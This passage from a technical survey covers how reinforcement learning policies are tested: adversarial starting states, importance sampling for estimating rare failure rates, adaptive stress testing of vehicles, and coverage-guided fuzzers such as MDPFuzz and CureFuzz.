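In the Cross layout, random items reduced the self-play agents' score by 91%, and chosen items eliminated almost all of the rest. These agents can barely cook in a kitchen with a few things lying around, a weakness common enough that a tester would have found it within a handful of random trials. The co-play agents in Coordination Ring coped fairly well with random items, and choosing the items made more difference to them.

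The altered kitchens seem solvable, since agents that Wang and Liu retrained scored about 200 in Cross against the same kind of attack.

### Starts that are hard for every policy

An earlier attack on starting states had a different purpose. In 2018, Panda and Vorobeychik, in *Scalable Initial State Interdiction for Factored MDPs*, studied a defender who changes the starting state of, say, a computer network to make an intruder's task harder. The defender solves

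$$\min_{x_0'}\ V(x_0',\pi^*)+\sum_i\rho_i\,|x'_{i0}-x_{i0}|$$

where $x_0$ is the original start, $x_0'$ the altered one, and $\rho_i$ the cost of changing variable $i$. There is no fixed limit on the number of changes, but each one has to be worth its cost. An infinite cost rules a change out.

The intruder responds with the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Because this policy covers every starting state, the defender can compute its value function once and then search over starting states. When a neural network estimates the value function, Panda and Vorobeychik's simplest search changes one variable at random and keeps the change if the total falls. On test problems with up to 60 variables, their optimised starting states hurt the intruder much more than random changes did.

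This method finds starts that are bad for every policy, so it is unsuitable for testing a particular one. Replacing $V(x_0',\pi^*)$ with the tested policy's value would be closer to what Wang and Liu do, but a low value could still result from either a weak policy or a difficult start. Maximising the gap between the optimal value and the tested policy's value would find starts where the policy causes the poor result, but testers rarely know the optimal value.

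### One change against many

An attacker who falsifies observations in an 800-step game of Overcooked would have 800 chances to push the policy off course. Wang and Liu's attacker has only one, at the start, and the policy can undo the damage afterwards. Young and Pugeault's more stable policies, such as those for balancing a pole, would correct a small change to the starting angle, but false observations could mislead them again at every step.

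An onion on a counter stays in every later observation until a cook picks it up, and Wang and Liu's approximation relies on this persistence. Their results are therefore better evidence about obstacles, terrain and misplaced objects than about a robot's starting pose or speed, which the robot may correct within a few steps.

Attacks on the initial conditions have a big advantage for testing because the resulting episodes could really happen. Someone might leave three onions on the counters by accident. By contrast, the hopper's drop from 3,168 to 734 requires specific errors in the sensor readings at each step, which ordinary noise hardly ever produces, as the random-noise results show. A hostile opponent also produces physically possible episodes, but it has to keep up its odd behaviour throughout the game.

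### Whether unfamiliar states explain the failures

The evidence is mixed on whether all of these attacks succeed because they put the policy in situations it never met in training. If they do, testers could find failures just by looking for unfamiliar states.

Gleave and colleagues provide some support for this. They recorded the activations of the victim's network during games against a normal opponent and fitted a statistical model to them. Under this model, the activations in games against the adversary were less likely than those in games against any other opponent.

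Lim and Soh also changed the training. Their robots had originally trained with a human who took random steps and so covered little of the area. Lim and Soh made the human walk in one direction for several steps at a time, which covered much more of it. Robots trained with this human averaged at least 5.27 out of 6 points against every adversary. This is a small game with five robots, but it is the most direct evidence that unfamiliarity was the cause.

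In Overcooked, random items did more harm after Wang and Liu removed the placements common in normal play. Their co-play agents, which had experienced more varied games, resisted the attack better at first, but after the extra training this advantage was clear in only two of the six layouts.

Gleave and colleagues also provide the first evidence against the explanation. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, even though the random opponent produced activations in the victim almost as unlikely as those the adversary produced. Both opponents won 30% to 50% of games in a penalty shootout, but most victims coped well with strange behaviour that was not designed to beat them.

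Observation attacks fit the explanation even less well. When random noise and a deliberate attack change the sensor readings by the same amount, only the attack does serious damage, because the damage depends on the direction of the change. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the altered frame could look identical to an ordinary one, and the game was in a familiar state, at least until the policy started making mistakes.

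KataGo is harder to classify. Its later networks had trained on ring positions and still lost in new ones. Either familiarity isn't enough to prevent these losses, or the new rings were unfamiliar to the network in ways that human players would consider trivial. This ambiguity is a problem for explaining failures by unfamiliarity, because a loose enough definition of "unfamiliar" covers almost any failure.

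Unfamiliar starts are therefore a sensible place to look for failures, but many of them will be harmless. In Overcooked, the chosen kitchens hurt performance more than random ones that were just as unusual. A search also needs some indication of which unfamiliar starts are dangerous. This can come from gradients, the scores of earlier episodes, or a model that learns to predict failures, as in Uesato and colleagues' work.

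## Estimating how often a policy fails when failures are rare

An attack can show that a policy fails from some initial condition, but anyone deciding whether to use the policy also needs to know how often it will fail. The simplest way to estimate this is random testing: draw initial conditions from the start distribution, run the policy from each, and divide the number of failures by the number of episodes. This works well for a policy that fails on 1.6% of terrains, like the walker that Kang and colleagues tested, but it can miss failures completely when they are much rarer.

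### Limits of random testing

If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each episode, the chance that $n$ independent episodes contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. The humanoid that Uesato and colleagues trained falls about once in 110,000 episodes, so 100,000 random episodes have a 40% chance of containing no fall. Even 300,000 episodes, more than the humanoid's training took, have about a 7% chance of containing no fall.

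If $n$ episodes pass without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate $p$ is at most about $3/n$, the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For 100,000 clean episodes the limit is about 1 in 33,000. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one test in 20 would be clean. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski et al., 2026) gives the general version, which also covers tests with some failures. A single failure in $n$ episodes raises the limit to about $4.7/n$. These limits hold only for the start distribution used in the test.

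Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its cars must crash less than once per 100 million miles to be worth using. By the $3/n$ rule, the company would need about 300 million miles without a crash to show this.

Measuring a failure rate takes more episodes than bounding it. The typical relative error of an estimate based on $k$ failures is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. For the humanoid, this takes 11 million episodes.

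Random testing also makes it hard to choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in training. When the evaluation ended, 36 had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. Longer measurements showed that reliability went up and down during training, so choosing the latest version would not have solved this problem.

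### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues need fewer episodes because they train a second neural network to predict which starts are dangerous. Given an initial condition $x$, this network outputs $f(x)$, an estimate of the true probability $f_*(x)$ that the policy fails from there. In their simulated driving task, $x$ is the shape of the track, and a failure is a collision with a wall. For the humanoid, $x$ is one of 60 million standing poses taken from successful runs by another trained agent, which is good evidence that the poses are solvable.

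The finished humanoid fails only about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely to provide training data for the predictor. Earlier versions of the same agent failed much more often, and the training log already contains their starting states and outcomes. The predictor therefore learns from the log, excluding the beginning of training, when the agent failed from almost any starting state. Its inputs also include the training step and the amount of random exploration in the agent's actions, so that it can distinguish weak versions of the agent from strong ones.

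This can work, for example, when the failure probability is a product $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g(x)$ is the difficulty of start $x$ and $h(\theta)$ is the weakness of agent version $\theta$. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it provides 100 times as many failures per episode from which to learn $g$. The predictor may get $h$ badly wrong for the final agent, but that error multiplies every prediction by the same factor, so the ranking of starts stays the same.

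To find a failure, the method draws 10,000 random poses (or 1,000 tracks), computes $f$ for each, and runs the policy only from the one with the highest prediction. It repeats this until the policy fails. Evaluating $f$ takes much less computation than simulating an episode.

### Importance sampling

Choosing dangerous starts on purpose makes failures more common than they would be in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. If ordinary starts have density $p_X$ and the tester draws starts from another density $q$, the estimated failure rate is

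$$\hat p=\frac{w(x_1)\,c_1+w(x_2)\,c_2+\dots+w(x_n)\,c_n}{n},\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_X(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $x_i$ is the start of episode $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if that episode fails and 0 if it does not. A start that the tester draws ten times as often as usual gets a weight of one tenth. The estimate is unbiased because $q$ cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p]=\int q(x)\,\frac{p_X(x)}{q(x)}\,f_*(x)\,dx=\int p_X(x)\,f_*(x)\,dx=p$$

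This holds even if the predictor is poor, provided $q$ is above zero wherever failures can occur. A poor predictor does make the estimate noisier. Uesato and colleagues prove that the density with the least variance is

$$q^*(x)\propto p_X(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)}$$

Under this rule, a start that always fails gets only ten times as many draws as an equally common start that fails 1% of the time. Drawing in proportion to $f_*$ itself would make the ratio 100. The rare failures from the second start would have large weights and add a lot of noise. In practice, the method draws an ordinary start, keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and runs the policy only from the starts it keeps.

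Suppose 1% of starts are hard, and the policy fails 1% of the time from those and never from the rest. Its failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. If a tester draws hard starts half the time instead of 1% of the time, each hard start gets a weight of $0.01/0.5=0.02$. One episode in 200 now fails, 50 times as many as before, but each failure counts for 0.02, so the expected estimate is still 1 in 10,000. With 10,000 episodes, random testing would find one failure on average, with a typical error as large as the failure rate itself. The weighted test would find about 50, with a typical error of about 14% of the rate.

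### Savings in driving and humanoid tests

The table gives the number of episodes each method needed to find a failure and to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a failure: random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Finding a failure: with predictor | 5 | 33 |
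| Median saving | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Estimating the rate: random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimating the rate: with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Saving | 14-fold | 34-fold |

The savings are much smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding failures. A search can run every episode from the starts with the highest predicted risk of failure, but an estimate also has to include the milder starts, which may account for much of the total rate.

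The time savings are also smaller. Finding a humanoid failure took an average of 77 hours with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the search was 61 times faster overall. Of the 50 humanoid versions, the one selected using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one selected using random testing.

### Whether weak and strong agents fail from the same starts

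The predictor is useful only if the final agent fails from roughly the same kinds of starts as its weaker versions, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the failures look nothing alike. They also tried rerunning the starts that had caused failures in training. This beat random testing for most of the humanoids, but one of the five passed from all of those starts and still failed from others.

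*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. It reran the final agents from logged starts in three tasks (parking a car, keeping a humanoid upright and driving a small car called DonkeyCar). The percentages below are approximate, calculated from the paper's counts and failure rates.

| Task | Starts rerun | Logged failures that still fail | Logged passes that now fail |
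|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 40% | 0.5% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 41% | 4% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 62% | 6% |

A start that caused a failure in training is about ten times as likely as other starts to make the final humanoid or DonkeyCar agent fail, and about 90 times as likely for the parking agent. So the assumption holds well enough to guide a search. But passes were so much more common in the log that more than half of the final humanoid's failures came from starts it had passed in training, which replaying old failures would miss.

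Some of these changes may be due to chance. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, point out that an agent takes random exploratory actions during training, and one of these may have caused a logged failure. These agents also fail in 1% to 13% of episodes, so the comparison may not apply to an agent that fails once in 110,000.

Biagiola and Tonella also train a predictor on the log, but they use it to modify starts. For example, their method might take a parking layout that once caused a failure and turn the car to face away from its space, if this raises the predicted chance of failure. They report finding 50% more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues. Xu and colleagues object that such a search can rediscover failures already in the log. When they counted only new failures, they found 11.2 in 50 parking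 tests by modifying starts with a genetic algorithm, and 2.7 by ranking random starts with the same kind of predictor. On DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm found 5.5 and ranking found 6.4.

Xu and colleagues propose using a world model as the predictor, which is a network that learns to simulate whole episodes. It simulates several episodes from a given start and averages their predicted chances of failure. In 50 parking tests, it found 14.5 new failures on average, compared with 0.5 for random testing. These results only measure how well it finds failures, since Xu and colleagues do not use it to estimate a failure rate.

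### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system could fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to an aircraft collision avoidance system. A reinforcement learning agent controls the disturbances, such as sensor noise, and tries to cause a failure using disturbances that are as probable as possible. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

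$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t}\ P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad s_t\in E$$

where $a_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $E$ is the set of failure states. The simulator usually begins from a given initial state, so the method varies what happens after the start. If the only disturbance allowed were a change to the initial state, it would find the most probable start that leads to failure.

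Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, reward an agent for finding likely disturbances that lead to a collision. At each step the agent earns $\log p(a_t)$, the log-probability of its disturbance. These rewards sum to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so the agent prefers likely disturbances. An episode that ends without a collision brings a penalty, which is larger if the vehicles never came close.

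One study tested a commercial truck's planning software in a simulated highway scenario where another vehicle cuts in front, with noise added to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. There were no collisions in 2,000 random episodes, which by the $3/n$ rule only shows that the collision rate is below about 0.15%. Adaptive stress testing trains an agent to choose the noise, and the trained agent caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 episodes. This is not a failure rate, because the noise was not random. The planner relies on rules and optimisation instead of a learned policy, so the result shows that the search works on robust software but is little evidence about neural networks.

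The trained agent still caused a collision in all 200 episodes when Warner and colleagues changed the cut-in distance by 5 metres in either direction, but the collisions all followed a similar pattern. Corso, Du and colleagues had already found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) that the method tends to repeat the same types of failure and to choose scenarios where failure is unavoidable. They address this by building knowledge of the driving task into the search.

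Warner and colleagues also tried a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate samples by removing noise from random data. They repeatedly used it to generate disturbances, kept the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, and retrained it on those. It caused only nine collisions in 300 episodes, but they were more varied and the disturbances behind them were far more probable. Four count as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it could. However, the required braking passed that limit only about a quarter of a second before impact on average, so earlier braking might have prevented some of them.

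Lee offers another way to deal with unavoidable failures by searching for cases where one system fails and another does not. This is similar to running a second policy to check that a start is solvable.

### Importance sampling in recent robot tests

Importance sampling becomes harder when a tester controls disturbances throughout the episode, because the episode's weight is then the product of the weights at every step. If each of 100 steps contributes a factor of 1.1, the total is nearly 14,000, and a single failure can dominate the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reduces this problem by learning which disturbances to use in each state, while leaving the start distribution unchanged. Tests that vary only the initial condition avoid the problem because each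 episode's weight has only one factor.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used a learned risk score to test a simulated four-legged robot trained by reinforcement learning on bumpy terrain. It estimated the robot's failure rate at 3.58 in 10,000. The 120,000 weighted episodes contained at least 681 failures, whereas random testing would have produced about 43.

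They also tested a physical robot arm that puts a banana on a plate, using the risk score to choose where the objects start. From 50 trials, they estimated that the imitation-trained policy $\pi_{0.5}$ fails 11% of the time, with a 95% interval of 6% to 17%. The trials were weighted so unevenly that their effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, was only about 12. The interval comes from resampling the same 50 trials, so it can't account for kinds of failure that didn't occur in them.

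Dietrich and colleagues derive a guarantee for weighted tests of initial conditions. They draw a fraction $\alpha$ of starts from a region that seems dangerous and the rest from the ordinary start distribution, so no weight can exceed $W_{\max}=1/(1-\alpha)$. With confidence $1-\beta$, the failure rate is then at most

$$\bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W_{\max}$$

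where $\bar Z$ is the weighted estimate, $\hat V$ the variance of the individual weighted outcomes and $N$ the number of episodes.

If the test finds no failures, this limit at 95% confidence is about $8.6\,W_{\max}/N$, which is weaker than the $3/N$ from random testing. The weighted test gives a tighter guarantee only when random testing would find at least about 20 failures. In simulations of a quadrotor with a conventional controller, whose true failure rate was about 1.37%, a million weighted episodes gave a limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for random testing. The gain was small partly because the region identified as dangerous left out some failures.

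### Coverage of the failure set

In rare-event testing, coverage means how much of the range of a policy's failures the sampling reaches. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) scores coverage from 0 to 1, separately from the share of generated episodes that fail. A method that keeps causing the same crash can produce a high share of failures and still have low coverage.

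Poor coverage can make an estimated failure rate far too low without any warning. In the earlier example, suppose another 1% of starts also fail 1% of the time, but the tester mistakes them for easy ones. The true failure rate is now 2 in 10,000, but if the tester draws only the known hard starts, the estimate settles at 1 in 10,000 however many episodes the tester runs.

Continuing to draw the apparently easy starts half the time makes the estimate unbiased again, but most tests of 10,000 episodes still give an estimate that is too low. Such a test has about a 60% chance of containing no failure from the missed group, in which case the estimate is usually close to 1 in 10,000 and looks precise. If one failure from that group does occur, its weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about 3 in 10,000.

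Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this can happen with a simple bell curve. If a standard normal variable causes a failure whenever it is above 3 or below −2, the true failure rate is about 2.4%. A tester who knows only about the upper region might centre the sampling on 3, and would then draw a value below −2 only about once in 3.5 million tries. The estimate would be about 0.13%, roughly one-eighteenth of the true rate, and its measured error would look small.

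They found the same problem in a two-dimensional test with two failure regions. A common method that fits a single bell curve to the failures found only one region. Its estimates of the failure rate were about 50% too low, even though its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Fitting two bell curves worked well, but a tester would not normally know how many regions there are. Their method calculates an upper limit on the failure rate by assuming that anything more extreme than a failing case also fails. This assumption is plausible for how hard the car in front brakes, but less so for a humanoid's pose, where bending one joint further might restore its balance.

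Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor has good coverage because missing a group of failures would greatly increase the variance of the estimates. But as the bell-curve example shows, this increase can go unnoticed when the missed failures never appear in the sample. Better evidence is that their weighted estimates came within a factor of three of the failure rates found in separate random tests of 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. Most testers couldn't run a check that large.

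Uesato and colleagues also propose a safeguard that takes less computation. They run random and predictor-guided tests side by side, which takes at most twice as much computation as random testing alone. They use the random estimate if it includes at least several failures and the weighted one otherwise. The random episodes also limit how often failures missed by the predictor can occur. If 100,000 of them pass without a failure, the $3/n$ rule gives 95% confidence that the total failure rate, including any group of failures the predictor missed, is at most about 3 in 100,000.

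## Coverage-guided fuzz testing of policies

A predictor trained on past failures can miss new kinds of failure. Coverage-guided fuzz testing searches for these by favouring initial conditions that lead to behaviour not seen in earlier tests.

### From code coverage to neuron coverage

A coverage-guided fuzzer for ordinary software records which parts of the program's code run on each input. If a mutated input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it again later.

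This helps because programs tend to check their input step by step. Suppose a program crashes only on files that begin with three particular bytes, which it checks one at a time. A random file has about a 1 in 17 million chance of passing all three checks. A fuzzer can keep a file that passes the first check and then work on the second byte. If it always changes the right byte, it needs about 256 tries per byte, or fewer than 800 in all.

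Code coverage is almost useless for testing a neural network, because every input goes through the same additions and multiplications. DeepXplore, a testing system from 2017, measured neuron coverage instead. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines this as the proportion of a network's neurons that the tests activate. *DeepTest* (2017) applied the measure to networks that steer cars. Coverage varied with the steering output, which suggested that it could guide the search for unusual cases.

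*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on such methods, which assume that tests with greater coverage are more likely to find errors. This makes sense for ordinary software, because a bug in a line of code can't cause a crash until that line runs. In a neural network, a bad steering decision depends on the values of many neurons at once rather than on a fault in a single neuron, and earlier tests may already have activated every one of those neurons without exposing the error.

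Another difficulty with policies is that neuron coverage ignores how one input leads to the next. A walk of 300 steps, for example, feeds 300 inputs to the network. Pang and colleagues also point out that a network has a fixed number of neurons while a sequence of states can be any length, and that counting active neurons requires access to the network's internals.

In *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020) examined neuron coverage on Mountain Car, a task where a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to build enough speed to climb out. They trained two networks of different designs. On average, 95% of the first network's neurons and 86% of the second's activated at some point in training. The first network reached the top in 42% of test episodes and the second in 77%. The correlation between neuron coverage and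 reward was −0.06 for the first network and −0.56 for the second.

High coverage therefore did not indicate a good policy. The study is small, and it leaves open whether tests with higher coverage find more failures, which coverage-guided fuzzing depends on. *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* notes recent evidence that raising neuron coverage may even be harmful.

Neuron activations carry some information about failures. Pang and colleagues plotted them for five models and found that activations from crash sequences clustered separately from those of normal runs. However, the crash sequences include the moments just before the crash. A robot that is already toppling will produce unusual activations whatever made it topple, so the plots don't show that the network was behaving unusually when it made its mistake.

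### The MDPFuzz algorithm

MDPFuzz, the fuzzer that Pang and colleagues built for policies, measures coverage by the states an episode passes through. It needs to see only those states and the total reward. It works as follows:

1. For two hours, draw random starts and put them in a pool. Run the policy from each one, and again from a slightly altered copy.
2. Pick a start from the pool, favouring those where the small alteration changed the reward most.
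3. Change the chosen start at random and check that the result is valid.
4. Run the policy from the changed start for a fixed number of steps, between 100 and 300 depending on the task.
5. If the test oracle reports a crash, save the start as a failure. Otherwise, add it to the pool if its total reward is lower than its parent's or if its sequence of states is new.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 12 hours.

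The score that decides which start to pick is its sensitivity:

$$E(s_0)=\frac{|r-r_\Delta|}{\|\Delta s\|_2}$$

Here $r$ is the total reward from the start $s_0$, $r_\Delta$ is the total reward after a small random change $\Delta s$, and the denominator is the size of that change. If a change of size 2 lowers the reward from 290 to 230, the sensitivity is 30, and MDPFuzz picks that start 30 times as often as one with a sensitivity of 1.

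Sensitivity is an imprecise guide. It comes from a single random change, so another change might give a very different score. It also treats a large improvement in return the same as a large drop. Where returns are as rough as Wang, Herbert and Gao's theory allows, the score depends heavily on the size of the change, because it divides the difference in return by that size, and a smaller change may alter the return almost as much.

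The lower-reward rule moves the search, one mutation at a time, towards starts where the policy does badly. This works when the reward falls gradually as the policy gets closer to a crash, but not when the reward stays flat until the crash itself. For example, a walker that clears a pit by a centimetre earns about as much as one that clears it easily. The rule that keeps new sequences exists partly to let the search continue when rewards stop falling.

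### Crashes from changed starts

MDPFuzz changes only the initial state because edits in the middle of an episode can produce impossible sequences, such as a car jumping sideways between two frames. Pang and colleagues support this choice with their forced-steering experiment, in which extreme steering in half of all frames caused collisions in only 11.5% of drives. MDPFuzz found 164 collisions by changing only initial states.

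The two figures aren't directly comparable. The 164 collisions came from about 3,500 changed starts, a rate below 5%, so forced steering caused crashes more often per drive. Changing the start has the advantage that the policy makes every decision that follows. In one of these episodes, the car starts from rest, accelerates without turning the wheel, and hits a fence five seconds later.

MDPFuzz found 598 crash sequences across five models in 12-hour runs. The table gives the averages over three runs for each model. Only three of the five models were trained with reinforcement learning.

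| Task | Training method | Changed starts | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in the CARLA simulator | Reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 |
| Driving in the CARLA simulator | Imitation | 3,167 | 88 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | Supervised learning | 161,543 | 136 |
| Three agents sharing a space (Coop Navi) | Reinforcement learning | 531,200 | 81 |
| BipedalWalker | Reinforcement learning | 6,602 | 124 |

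The crash counts differ by at most a factor of about two, but crashes per 1,000 changed starts range from 47 for the first driving model to 0.15 for Coop Navi. The crash count after 12 hours depends on how fast the simulator runs as well as how weak the policy is.

For the walker, 1.9% of the changed terrains caused a fall. Kang and colleagues later measured a 1.6% failure rate on random terrains for what appears to be the same freely available policy. If it is the same, the search was barely better than random sampling in this task, although Pang and colleagues report almost no crashes among their own random starts.

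### The density of a state sequence

MDPFuzz fits a probability density to the sequences of states it has already seen and counts another sequence as new if its density is low. For the driving task, where an episode has 100 states of 17 numbers each, this took Pang and colleagues 0.25 seconds however many sequences came before. Comparing a sequence with every earlier one took 54 seconds with 1,000 stored sequences and 157 seconds with 3,000.

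A whole drive is a list of 1,700 numbers, and fitting a density to so many numbers at once is impractical. The Markov property makes the problem smaller. Once the policy is fixed, the next state depends only on the current one, so the density of a sequence of $M$ states splits into factors:

$$p(s_0,\dots,s_{M-1})=p(s_0)\prod_{i=1}^{M-1}p(s_i|s_{i-1})=p(s_0)\prod_{i=1}^{M-1}\frac{p(s_{i-1},s_i)}{p(s_{i-1})}$$

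The right-hand side needs only two densities, one for single states (17 numbers) and one for pairs of consecutive states (34 numbers). MDPFuzz estimates each with a Gaussian mixture model, which is a weighted sum of bell curves:

$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x\,|\,\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Each curve has a weight $\phi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a spread $\Sigma_k$. According to Mazouni and Gotlieb, the original experiments used ten curves and a threshold of 0.01. When a sequence's density falls below the threshold, MDPFuzz updates both mixtures to include it. In an example from Pang and colleagues, the update raises a sequence's density from 0.008 to 0.048, so a similar sequence would no longer count as new.

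The formula is exact only if the recorded states contain everything that affects what happens next. MDPFuzz records what the policy observes, and the walker's observation of 24 numbers leaves out the terrain beyond the range of its lasers. Two walks can therefore look identical for many steps and then diverge for reasons the model cannot represent.

### The trouble with a fixed threshold

The density multiplies one ratio for every time step, so small differences compound. A hundred ratios of 0.5 multiply to about $8\times10^{-31}$, and a hundred ratios of 2 to about $10^{30}$. A threshold of 0.01 hardly discriminates on such a scale, because most sequences will fall far above or far below it. If we ignore $p(s_0)$, a sequence with 100 ratios of 0.95 has a product of 0.006 and counts as new, while one with 100 ratios of 0.96 has a product of 0.017 and does not.

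The result also depends on the units, because each ratio is a probability density for the next state and, like a population density, has units. If a tester records one of the car's coordinates in centimetres instead of metres, every ratio becomes 100 times smaller. The product of 100 ratios then shrinks by a factor of $10^{200}$, so a drive that counted as familiar can count as new.

Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the released code caps each ratio at 1, unlike the published formula. The cap prevents the product from growing very large, but it also prevents familiar steps from offsetting unfamiliar ones. Seven ratios of 0.5 therefore reduce the product to 0.008 or less, however familiar the other steps are. Longer episodes have more chances to contain seven such steps, so they are more likely to count as new.

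Averaging the logarithms of the ratios would put short and long episodes on the same scale, though the tester would still need a threshold suited to the units. Pang and colleagues reported more crashes with the density rule than without it, but in their replication, Mazouni and Gotlieb found fewer crashes with the rule in most tasks.

### What other fuzzers count as new

He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, replace the density with a measure of curiosity. Their fuzzer, CureFuzz, uses two small networks with the same structure. The target network $T$ has random weights that never change. The predictor network $P$ learns to reproduce the target's output on the states that the tests visit. The curiosity score of a state is the predictor's error:

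$$i(s)=\|T(s)-P(s)\|^2$$

The predictor's error is smaller for states like those it has trained on than for unfamiliar ones. CureFuzz averages this error over the episode, which avoids the exploding product, but three very strange steps in a walk of 300 barely change the average. The calculation takes about 0.01 seconds per walk, compared with 0.97 for MDPFuzz.

To choose which start to change next, CureFuzz combines three quantities:

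$$E=e^{-\alpha r}+e^{\beta i}+\gamma r'$$

Here $r$ is the total reward, $i$ is the average curiosity score, and $r'$ is the distance between the final states of two runs from almost identical starts. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight these terms. The fuzzer can therefore prioritize a start because the policy did badly, because the episode was unfamiliar, or because a tiny change to the start altered the final state.

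He et al. also measured how much of the state space each fuzzer reached. They divided every dimension into equal bins and counted the occupied cells. For the driving policy trained by reinforcement learning, CureFuzz covered 8.0% of the cells with five bins per dimension and 3.4% with ten. In Coop Navi, its coverage was 0.059% with five bins and on the order of $10^{-18}$ with 100.

The choice of bins also changes the comparison between fuzzers, so a claim that one has better coverage than another means little unless the grid is also reported. He et al. counted crashes in different cells as distinct. With five bins, CureFuzz found 10 distinct crashes of the driving policy and MDPFuzz found 9. With 100 bins, CureFuzz found 89 and MDPFuzz found 30.

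SeqDivFuzz, described by Kang and colleagues, checks for novelty while the episode is still running. It uses a Siamese network, which passes two inputs through the same weights and compares the results, to judge how similar the current sequence is to stored ones. If they are too similar, SeqDivFuzz stops the episode and tries another initial state. This saves simulation time, but two walking episodes can be nearly identical until they reach a pit that only one of them clears, and stopping early would then miss the failure.

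*Generative Model Based Testing on Decision Making Policies* uses a diffusion model to generate initial states and rewards the model for episodes that end in unusual states. He et al. point out that this reward ignores everything before the final state. Two crashes into the same wall at the same angle count as the same result, even if one car handled a bend badly and the other swerved to avoid a pedestrian.

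Another approach is to collect varied failures from the outset. In *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues use quality-diversity search, an evolutionary method that looks for good solutions that differ from one another. Here, a good solution is an initial condition that makes the policy fail. The tester has to choose which features of behaviour make two solutions different. If those features are only a walker's speed and body angle, a fall into a pit and a trip over a stump may look the same.

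STARLA relies on predicted failure more than on novelty. Mazouni and colleagues describe it as a genetic algorithm whose individuals are episodes and whose genes are state-action pairs. The algorithm recombines parts of episodes, and a machine-learning model predicts whether the result would fail, so the tester doesn't have to run the policy during the search. But a recombined episode may be something the policy would never produce, so the tester has to run the policy afterwards to confirm each failure.

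In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues look for starting states that are close to failure. Their method, which they tried on agents that play Super Mario Bros., first searches for any sequence of actions that completes the game. Whenever the search reaches a dead end, such as a fall into a pit, it backtracks and tries another action. A boundary state is a point on the successful route where a different action led only to dead ends.

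The tester then replays the successful route up to a boundary state, or a few steps before or after it, and hands control to the agent. The original route went on to reach the goal, which is good evidence that the agent could have done so too. The method resembles the relay test of Lan and colleagues, but the tester chooses the most dangerous moments for the handover.

If outcomes are random, the search has to repeat each action to see what it can lead to. To have a 90% chance of seeing an outcome with a probability of 0.1, it needs 22 repetitions:

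$$\frac{\ln(1-0.9)}{\ln(1-0.1)}\approx 21.9$$

This requires a lot of computation when rare outcomes matter. Observing an outcome with a probability of 0.001 would take about 2,300 repetitions of every action in every state the search visits.

Tappler and colleagues also use a genetic algorithm to evolve varied routes through the game, scoring them partly by how much of the state space they cover. They start the agent from points along these routes and compare its average performance with that of the routes. Their coverage score measures the routes that supply the starting points, whereas MDPFuzz and CureFuzz measure the novelty of the tested policy's behavior.

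### Faults and impossible starts

All of these searches can produce starts that no policy could survive. One remedy is to restrict the changes so that every start remains solvable. Pang and colleagues limit aircraft speeds to 1,100 feet per second, make the walker's first 20 frames flat, and discard traffic layouts that the driving simulator rejects.

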